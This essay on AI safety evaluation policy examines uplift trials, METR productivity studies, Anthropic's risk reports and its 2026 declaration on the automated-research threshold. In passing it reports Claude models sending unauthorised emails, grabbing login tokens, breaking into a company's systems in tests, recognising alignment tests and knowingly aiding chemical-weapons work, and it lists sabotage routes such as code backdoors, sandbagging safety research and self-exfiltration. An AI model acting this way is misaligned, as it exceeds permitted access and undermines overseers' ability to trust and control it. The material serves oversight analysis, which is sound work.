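Hong's trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and participants got access to both. The result therefore applies to the best models available that summer as a group rather than to any one of them. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, after Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had been released.

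Some of that delay affects only outsiders, since a developer that tests its own model can act as soon as it has analysed the data, without waiting for a paper. But eight weeks of laboratory work are hard to shorten, and recruitment adds more time. The practitioners said that rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion. Researchers also can't simply rerun a trial on the next model as they would a benchmark, because they'd have to recruit new people.

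Total costs are hard to find, but the cost of participants' time provides a rough minimum. Hong's participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their time would cost about $570,000, before staff, laboratory space and materials. A trial of the same length with 430 people per arm would cost about $3.2 million in wages. Planning trials use fewer hours per person but need expensive graders. Amazon's participants wrote roughly 700 plans, and each plan got four to six expert reviews. If each review takes an hour and graders are paid the $150 to $250 an hour quoted earlier for research scientists, grading alone would cost between $0.4 million and $1.1 million.

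A large developer can pay such sums, but finding enough suitable people is harder. Amazon invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and a laboratory trial needs people who are free for four hours every weekday for two months.

### Hazards, experts and unsafe models

A trial about weapons pays people to practise dangerous skills. Amazon asked its participants to play an attacker described in a one-page profile of the person's life and motives, and now has hundreds of attack plans to keep secure. Hong and colleagues avoided this by using harmless materials and tasks that didn't add up to a method for making anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the protocol, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing. Two funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the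 advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

The precautions that keep uplift trials safe also make them less realistic, and no ethical trial can avoid this. Participants in Hong's trial didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial can't show whether a novice could complete a whole project alone. Participants in Amazon's trial had to plan all of that but didn't carry any of it out, and the graders could only estimate whether a plan would work.

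Secrecy makes the results harder to judge. Three of the 16 studies the practitioners discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' published accounts often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Developers can give a full account to a few cleared reviewers and publish a shorter one. Anthropic already withholds some of its thresholds and results from the public but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. The public version should still include the number of participants, the time they had, the comparison tools and the confidence interval, none of which would help an attacker.

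Whether a trial should recruit novices or experts depends on which threshold is still undecided. Anthropic already applies the safeguards for its lower biological threshold to its strongest models, so another novice trial could only lead it to remove them. The result would be of little use unless Anthropic would actually consider doing so. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants and to work with outside organisations to develop new ones for the higher threshold.

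That threshold concerns replacing one of a few hundred specialists, so a trial with 140 people per arm would need 280 specialists, perhaps most of them. A developer can get more information from each expert by having everyone work both with and without the model, on different problems in random order, and comparing each person's results across the two conditions. It can also recruit scientists one level down and test whether the model brings them up to the specialists' standard, which is closer to what the threshold describes.

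A framework should require that trials, like benchmarks, test the model without its safeguards. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its planning trial, and the models in Hong's trial ran without safety classifiers. Safeguards may not be much of an obstacle anyway, since 89.6% of participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. Outside researchers can't run such a trial unless the developer gives them access, and both have to make sure that hundreds of participants don't use an unprotected model for anything else. Hong's team used its own laptops and phones, allowed access only during study sessions and logged what people did.

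The developer should also keep the model version fixed. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an unannounced update, and researchers could no longer use the earlier version.

### Software developers who won't work without AI

For the thresholds on automated AI research, the natural trial compares how fast people write software with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own projects. It randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result is out of date because the tools have changed a great deal, but it showed that a trial could contradict what nearly everyone expected.

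METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR called the data an unreliable measure of AI's effect on productivity, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to work without AI.

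Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

Which tasks people submit can change the result a lot. If all of someone's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% of the person's time overall. But if the person submits only the other 60% of tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for this reason, and that developers were likely getting more of a speed-up in early 2026 than a year earlier.

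A commitment that relies on this kind of trial would therefore become less informative as models become more useful, much as benchmarks do. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and tasks that it chooses itself, so that participants can't leave out the ones where AI helps most. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also prevent this selection, but it would make recruitment harder.

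Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to learn from gradual product launches, in which some users get a new tool before others. Unlike METR, an AI developer could do this with its own research teams, giving a new model to a random half of them two weeks before the rest. Everyone would keep the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI. The comparison would measure only what the new model adds, so the developer would have to combine results from several models to find the total speed-up. Two weeks is also too short to see much effect on long projects, and teams with the new model may share its output with the others. The trial would still provide better evidence than asking staff to estimate their own speed-up.

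### Every model, every big step or a rolling trial

The strictest commitment is a full trial for every new model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.8 in May, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. An eight-week trial for each, plus recruitment and analysis, would either delay almost every release by months or finish after the next model was out. A developer would probably respond by running small planning trials, which are quick but rarely rule anything out. For small models that still fail the old benchmarks, a trial would also waste money.

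Requiring a trial only after a large step in capability saves effort, but the benchmarks used to measure that step are the ones that have saturated. A time limit helps. For example, a framework could require a new trial at least once a year, however small the measured step. A developer could also take many small steps and never trigger a trial. The framework can prevent this by measuring each step from the last model that went through a trial rather than from the last model released.

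In a rolling trial, the developer or an outside organisation keeps a laboratory and a recruitment pipeline running continuously, and each new group of participants gets the strongest model then available. This removes the start-up delay and spreads the cost. Researchers can also reuse data from people who worked without the model. If they already had results from 430 people using the internet alone, they would need only about 110 new people with the new model to detect a rise from 5% to 15%, instead of 280 in two new arms.

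However, a comparison between new participants and old ones is no longer randomised. Search tools change and later recruits may know more about AI, so each round still needs some new participants working without the model to check whether the old results hold. Pooling results from different models has a similar drawback, because the average doesn't show how much the newest one helps.

A rolling trial is the best choice for biology, where several developers could share one laboratory and control group. It won't show that a particular model is below the threshold by its release date, so the developer should apply the threshold's safeguards in the meantime and use the trial's results to decide whether to keep them. If the developer has no adequate safeguards, as may happen at a higher threshold, it should run a trial of that model before releasing it widely.

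A negative result also needs an expiry date. Hong's estimate of 1.4 was reasonable evidence about the models of August 2025, but it would be a mistake to cite it for a model released a year later. Six months would be a workable limit for a rolling trial, or less if a new model is clearly stronger than the one participants used. After that, the developer could no longer claim to have ruled the threshold out.

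## Risk reports owed whatever the tests show

Harder benchmarks and uplift trials are both ways to establish whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Whatever the tests show, a developer can also commit to publishing, at fixed intervals, a written argument about the risk from its models, even if it believes all its models are below the threshold.

Promising a risk report whatever the tests show removes one reason for a developer to judge that its model is below a threshold. If a company owes a detailed account of its risks only after concluding that a model has crossed the threshold, it can avoid months of work and some bad publicity by concluding that the model hasn't. Good tests limit how far that judgement can stray from the truth, but saturated ones don't, and even honest people can favour the convenient answer.

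### From a threshold to a calendar

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" only if a model crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. In it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

Anthropic wrote a practice report before any model got that far. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in harmful ways, such as poisoning its successor's training data, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

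When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 the following month, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It wanted to comply with its policy without relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities." The promise made the comparison easier, because Anthropic could run a new model side by side with Opus 4.5 but could only argue about how the model compared with a hypothetical junior colleague.

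Under version 3.0 of the policy, the main duty no longer depends even on this comparison: Anthropic must report regularly on all its public models. It published the first report in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, just within the six-month limit.

Some reporting requirements still depend on comparing models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The regular reports leave out internal models that don't meet a similar test, except that Anthropic must include any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This last trigger is the most robust, because it depends on how the company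 uses a model, which staff can check without a benchmark.

### Inside a report

The 186-page August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. For each threat, Anthropic's policy requires evidence about what the models can do and how they behave, a description of the safeguards, and an assessment of the remaining risk. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, the company must say so, even if competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small.

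According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August edition, Anthropic formalised the misalignment argument more than the other two. It starts from eight pathways to catastrophe, which include back doors in code, deliberately poor work on safety research, and a model copying itself out of the company. Anthropic then divides misalignment into three types. Some is already known. Some is unknown but pervasive, so it would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations. The rest is unknown and appears only in narrow circumstances that testing could miss. For each type, the risk is

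probability that it exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned, that this would cause 1,000 units of harm without safeguards, and that safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm. The risk is then 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.3, or 6 units. But misalignment that got past every test may well get past the safeguards too, and if they prevent only 20% of the harm, the risk is 16 units. The blogger thezvi makes this objection to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He accepts the formula, which is true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure the inputs.

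The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if this one does. Because this is a claim about what models can't do, a developer that writes a risk report still faces the problem of uninformative tests, but it has to state how much of its argument depends on them.

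Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

The policy also requires Anthropic to disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from what the previous report described. Anthropic must also review any decision made since that report to use a more dangerous model internally.

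Before publication, Anthropic may redact details to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or people's privacy. It has to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees get the full text, so many people could notice a misleading redaction.

### How it differs from a system card and a safety case

| | System card | Risk report | Safety case |
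|---|---|---|---|
| When it is due | At a model's release | Every three to six months | Before a particular decision |
| What it covers | The new model | All public models, some internal ones, and the company's safeguards | One system in one use |
| Central question | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | How much risk is there in total? | Is it safe enough to go ahead? |
| If the answer is bad | The developer reports it | The developer reports it | The activity should not go ahead |

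System cards and risk reports share much of their evidence. The main difference is that a system card describes a model at release, while much of the risk depends on what happens later, such as how widely the company uses the model for its own research and whether its safeguards keep working.

A safety case has to support a conclusion. Bowman and colleagues used the term "risk report" instead because they were describing the level of risk as they saw it, not arguing that Anthropic had reduced it to a level fixed in advance. A developer can therefore fulfil its duty with a report that finds that the risk is high. This makes candour easier, since bad news doesn't put the developer in breach, but it also means that the report alone doesn't stop the developer from going ahead.

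### Two sabotage reports and their reviewers

Anthropic concluded in the pilot that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Its general reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

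METR had access to the unredacted text, an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of the underlying test data, and it interviewed key employees. It also asked whether any staff had blown the whistle about the report. The main disagreement in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the second reason. METR thought that Opus 4 could hold misaligned goals "instinctually", without spelling them out in its reasoning, and that the tests might not show it. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

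An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Since some of the remaining issues were new, the two sides must have settled at least eight minor and three significant ones before publication. METR considered the redactions justified. It also recommended that Anthropic specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. Every developer should have to do this, because otherwise readers can't tell whether losing a test has weakened the argument.

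Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and again rated the risk very low but not negligible. NDTV reported that the model had occasionally sent unauthorised emails to finish a task and had aggressively acquired login tokens during internal trials. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, 2026) reported that in some tests where the model operated a computer, it had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

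METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published that March, was more critical than its review of the pilot. METR agreed with the rating but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was mainly worried that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. Those tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that they had missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

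### The August report and the missing filter

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument still supported a rating of "very low", but the company went one step higher because it had become less certain. This was a sensible use of a report, since no single test score would have shown that the company had become less confident in its own reasoning.

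The disclosure about biological weapons was more serious. Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when the classifiers were introduced, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company quietly and retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons, although the rating did not go above "low".

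Webull reported that Anthropic had fixed the gap, found no evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. If one in ten million of the 133 million chats had been an attempt at misuse, there would have been about 13 to find.

The gap is evidence both for and against risk reports. Anthropic published its February report nine months into the gap without having noticed it. Report writers describe safeguards as they believe them to work, and if they are mistaken, even a careful argument based on that description will be wrong. But the duty to disclose departures from earlier descriptions covers this kind of failure, and a system card for a new model would have had no obvious place for it. Anthropic disclosed other lapses in the same report, such as training a model directly on misaligned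 behaviour during a production run and letting agents with access to sensitive resources operate without monitoring or restrictions. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of risk reports, changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much.

A developer can make such a gap less likely by testing the safeguards the way a user would encounter them. Before each report, staff who didn't build the classifiers could take harmless test questions that the classifiers are supposed to block and send them through every route people use to reach the model. If the questions get answers on a route, that route has no working filter. This check takes days rather than months and doesn't require knowing how capable the model is.

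### Publishing without having to act

Under Anthropic's policy, executives decide how to respond to a higher rating, and the company has promised delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In August it raised its misalignment rating and, Axios reported, did not slow development broadly. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the policy a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

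If information has value only when it can change a decision, a risk report is worthless unless someone would act on it, however honest it is. The reports so far have had some value by this standard. The pilot led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially and to change its training so that models' written reasoning would be more faithful and easier to monitor. Governments, customers and employees can also act on a report when the company doesn't. But no one is required to act, and people are probably least likely to do so when it would mean giving up the most.

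A framework can attach consequences to a risk report without turning it into a safety case. It could require the board to approve continued use of a model whenever a rating rises, and to publish its reasons. This would extend Anthropic's rule for decisions that rely heavily on the risk from competitors. A developer could avoid the vote by never raising a rating, which is one reason to have outsiders check the ratings.

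### Who checks the author

A company's own employees write the risk reports on its products. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the companies building the technology weren't being nearly careful enough. He objected mainly to the companies' culture, which no reporting rule would fix by itself.

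Anthropic addresses this with external review, but its policy requires a full review only if the company concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if the public version of the report omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. The first condition brings back the problem that the regular reports were meant to solve, because Anthropic can avoid the mandatory review by judging its models to be below the threshold. The Trust can also request a review, but when the August report came out, thezvi noted that the Trust hadn't done so.

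METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway, on weaker terms than the mandatory procedure offers. Under that procedure, reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They assess the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. They can publish anything except confidential information.

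Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access only to the internal version of the report, less than METR had for the pilot a year earlier. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during the publication process. But an unused veto can still make a reviewer cautious, and readers would never learn of a blocked review. The review was published on 20 October, 67 days after the report. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized METR's position as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

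Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and wants evaluators to have no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access and tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

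Critics think this isn't enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but reviewers can be useful without that power. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed, which contained a fourth case of a Claude model breaking into a real company's systems during a test (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

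An outsider can also write the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. With this arrangement, companies with a stake in the findings don't write the report, and METR applies the same method to all four, though it still depends on them for access.

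Redaction can limit what even a reviewer who has seen everything can report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying in its autumn work on AI research that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, as it explains at the start of its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Every external review should include this right. Readers still couldn't check the argument, but they would know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

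### How old the evidence can get

The August report covers Anthropic's models and activities up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, the longest delay the policy allows. The next report isn't due until mid-February 2027, by which time the evidence in the latest regular report could be seven months old. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 3.4-fold in that time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only a month after the August report.

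The lag is partly due to careful review. The pilot report's main draft was finished on 20 August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the report was published ten weeks later, after two groups of reviewers had commented. Monthly reports would leave little time for such review.

The extra analyses between reports are meant to cover this gap, but they depend on the company noticing that a new model is significantly more capable or dangerous, which it may not do if its tests have saturated. Suppose an internal model crosses a threshold the day after a report's coverage date, and the company doesn't consider it much riskier than the last one. Nothing in the reporting duty would reveal the crossing for months, and the next report might leave the model out. A framework could close part of this gap with triggers that need no capability test, as Anthropic does for large-scale autonomous research. Other possible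 triggers are a large increase in the computing power the company gives its own agents, or a new kind of access to its training systems.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. If the safety case fails, the run doesn't continue. Under a duty to report risks, by contrast, the run continues while the developer writes the report, and it may be over by the time anyone reads it.

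A safety case is also harder to write once the tests have saturated, because the developer can no longer use the simplest argument, which is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. The developer then has to show that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it had the ability, for example because it can't get out of its training environment or because thieves couldn't copy it. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra when it paused research workloads until they met a tougher security standard.

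Training also changes the model, so a safety case that is sound now may not be sound a month later. Each case would need a limit on how much further training it covers. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a safety case could expire at a similar point. The pilot took ten weeks from draft to publication. If later cases took as long, a developer that started writing only at the limit would have to pause training for ten weeks, so it would need to prepare the next case while the current one was still valid.

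The hardest part of requiring a safety case is deciding who accepts it. A developer waiting to start an expensive run has a much stronger motive to exaggerate the run's safety than one that only owes a report. If its own executives approve the argument, the requirement may delay the run without making it safer. A safety case therefore needs an outside judge even more than a risk report does. The judge could start with the regular reports. If a company described its safeguards as complete in one report and disclosed an eleven-month gap in the next, it should have to show that it has tested them before anyone accepts a case that relies on them.

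## An AI research threshold that may have been crossed before it was declared

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met its capability threshold for automated AI research. Less than three months earlier, it had written in its August risk report that it was still below that threshold. In between, METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. The case is a good test of whether risk reports and outside reviews can detect such a crossing, because there was all year to do so.

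### Two years of progress in one

This section concerns the "dramatic acceleration" part of the threshold, not the replacement of Anthropic's whole research staff. Under version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic considers this part met if it observes or expects AI capability gains at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

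A footnote adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes them work twice as fast, the project takes 75% as long, so research speeds up only 1.33-fold. Even if AI makes them work 12 times as fast, research speeds up only 1.85-fold, because the experiments take as long as before.

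Anthropic was right to base the threshold on progress rather than productivity. The danger is that models become more capable faster than anyone can test and secure them, and that doesn't happen if researchers write five times as much code but the models improve at the old pace. But progress is harder to observe. A company can ask its staff about their productivity this week, whereas it needs a series of finished models to see whether the pace has changed. Literally observing two years of progress in one takes a year, so the threshold can work as a warning only because it includes the words "or expect".

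Many of the available figures measure work instead. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic found in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development and collaborates on about 90% of staff's work. If the 26% took no time and AI made no difference to the rest, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, since Claude helps with most of the rest, or lower, if Claude leads work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Similarly, METR published a note arguing that AI plausibly more than doubles the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, which could be true well before the threshold is met.

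### From "very low" to "not yet twice as fast"

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on its staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found in its May review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that it agreed after seeing later evidence.

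METR objected, among other things, that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and so anticipated what happened next. It recommended that the company report more leading indicators, measures that change early enough to give a warning. METR, an outside reviewer, had therefore identified the right gap by May, six months before the declaration but three months after the report it was reviewing.

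METR published two versions of that review and recommends reading the original, which assesses the report as METR received it. The updated version anticipates changes that Anthropic planned to make. Other reviewers should also publish both versions, because otherwise a company that corrects its argument after criticism would leave no record of how weak its original argument was.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. CoBench, which doesn't measure the pace of research, still provided evidence that AI could not fully replace the staff.

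It is a little unclear whether the risk rating changed. The blog ai.rud.is describes it as staying at "low", with noticeably less conviction than before, but METR gives February's conclusion as "very low". Either Anthropic raised the rating by a step or the blog is using the word loosely. In both cases, a reader of the August report would have learned that Anthropic was less sure than before but still thought it was below the threshold.

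METR compared the public report with a private version and other non-public data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

It matters how the public report came to understate the acceleration. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose redactions, so if it had redacted the relevant figures, readers would at least know that something was missing. They would have had no such warning if it had described the speed-up in milder terms than in the private version, because only someone with both versions could detect the difference. External reviewers should therefore always get both and report whether the public one gives a fair impression, even if they can't reveal what differs.

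METR published its findings on 5 November, 83 days after the report, so readers who relied on the public version in August had no correction from METR until then.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a second report on the same day, about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked on it from 12 August, two days before the risk report came out, to 29 October. An unofficial German reprint, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists what Anthropic gave METR, including measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's analyses of the acceleration, and its forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff.

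METR's main measurement used Anthropic's capability index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This agrees with a simpler comparison by METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

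Internal models made a big difference to this estimate. Anthropic had read its index as showing a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, not a lasting acceleration. Thezvi accepts that someone who saw only the public models could make that case. A jump and an acceleration look alike at first because the newest models score above the old trend either way. After a jump, later models stay about the same distance above that trend, but after an acceleration the gap keeps growing.

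Three unreleased models helped settle the question. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Thezvi reports that the company's own estimates of the speed-up had already been rising, from 1.5-fold or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7-fold in the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between 1.7 and METR's 1.9 to the unreleased models.

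METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but that the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. One reason for doubt is that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. Another is that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

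The second doubt matters for the threshold because version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in July, also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If that earlier pace was, say, 20% faster than the one METR used as its baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to 1.58-fold.

### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up by scaling its training compute faster than before. Rodriguez goes through other explanations in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this number very uncertain.

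Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main source of progress. METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment, so it had little confidence in this finding.

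The most extreme figures came from informal Slack polls of staff, in which people who used the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The polls are still compatible with the index, since in the example above, people who are 12 times as fast speed up research only 1.85-fold.

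The policy's threshold is double the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it adds 0.72, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 without it. Progress is then 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, so on this reading the observed acceleration falls well short of the threshold. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet it.

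People can reasonably disagree about whether to read the policy this way. The footnote in version 3.1 refers only to "baseline" progress, and the separate condition about automation would be almost redundant if the comparison with that baseline already isolated AI's effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' findings together with the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. With an estimate of 1.9, the choice of baseline matters more than measuring more precisely.

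### The redacted evidence

METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could include a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

The redactions matter more to readers because the evidence doesn't point clearly in one direction. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. NDTV mentions disagreements within METR's team. Someone with access to the evidence might reasonably have arrived at 1.4 or 2.5, and outsiders can't tell which evidence would have led to either figure.

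Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought the company had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

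The second argument is good. If a faster pace is dangerous, so is knowing how to achieve it, and METR can't evaluate the causes of an acceleration without learning some of that. But this is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, not from readers who don't build AI models. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* describes calls for at least the US Congress to see the full text. A few officials or a second group of reviewers could check METR's reasoning without publishing anything.

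McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who decide whether its risk assessments are adequate. Even if he is right about every redaction, the public has to trust a decision by someone whose earlier judgement METR was examining.

### What Anthropic declared

Anthropic's position changed within eight days. In its share prospectus of 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company had not identified any current model as past it and was still evaluating the data.

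*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two Anthropic documents that seem to contradict each other. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." In an amendment to the prospectus a day later, it announced its determination that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

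Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card assesses only Mythos 5.2, whereas the amendment makes a forecast about Anthropic's progress as a whole. Anthropic was relying on the words "or expect" in its definition of dramatic acceleration. It did not claim that its models could replace its researchers or that any model could improve itself without people.

The threshold's row in version 3.1 of the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this point:

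- run ambitious research projects to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers in the world
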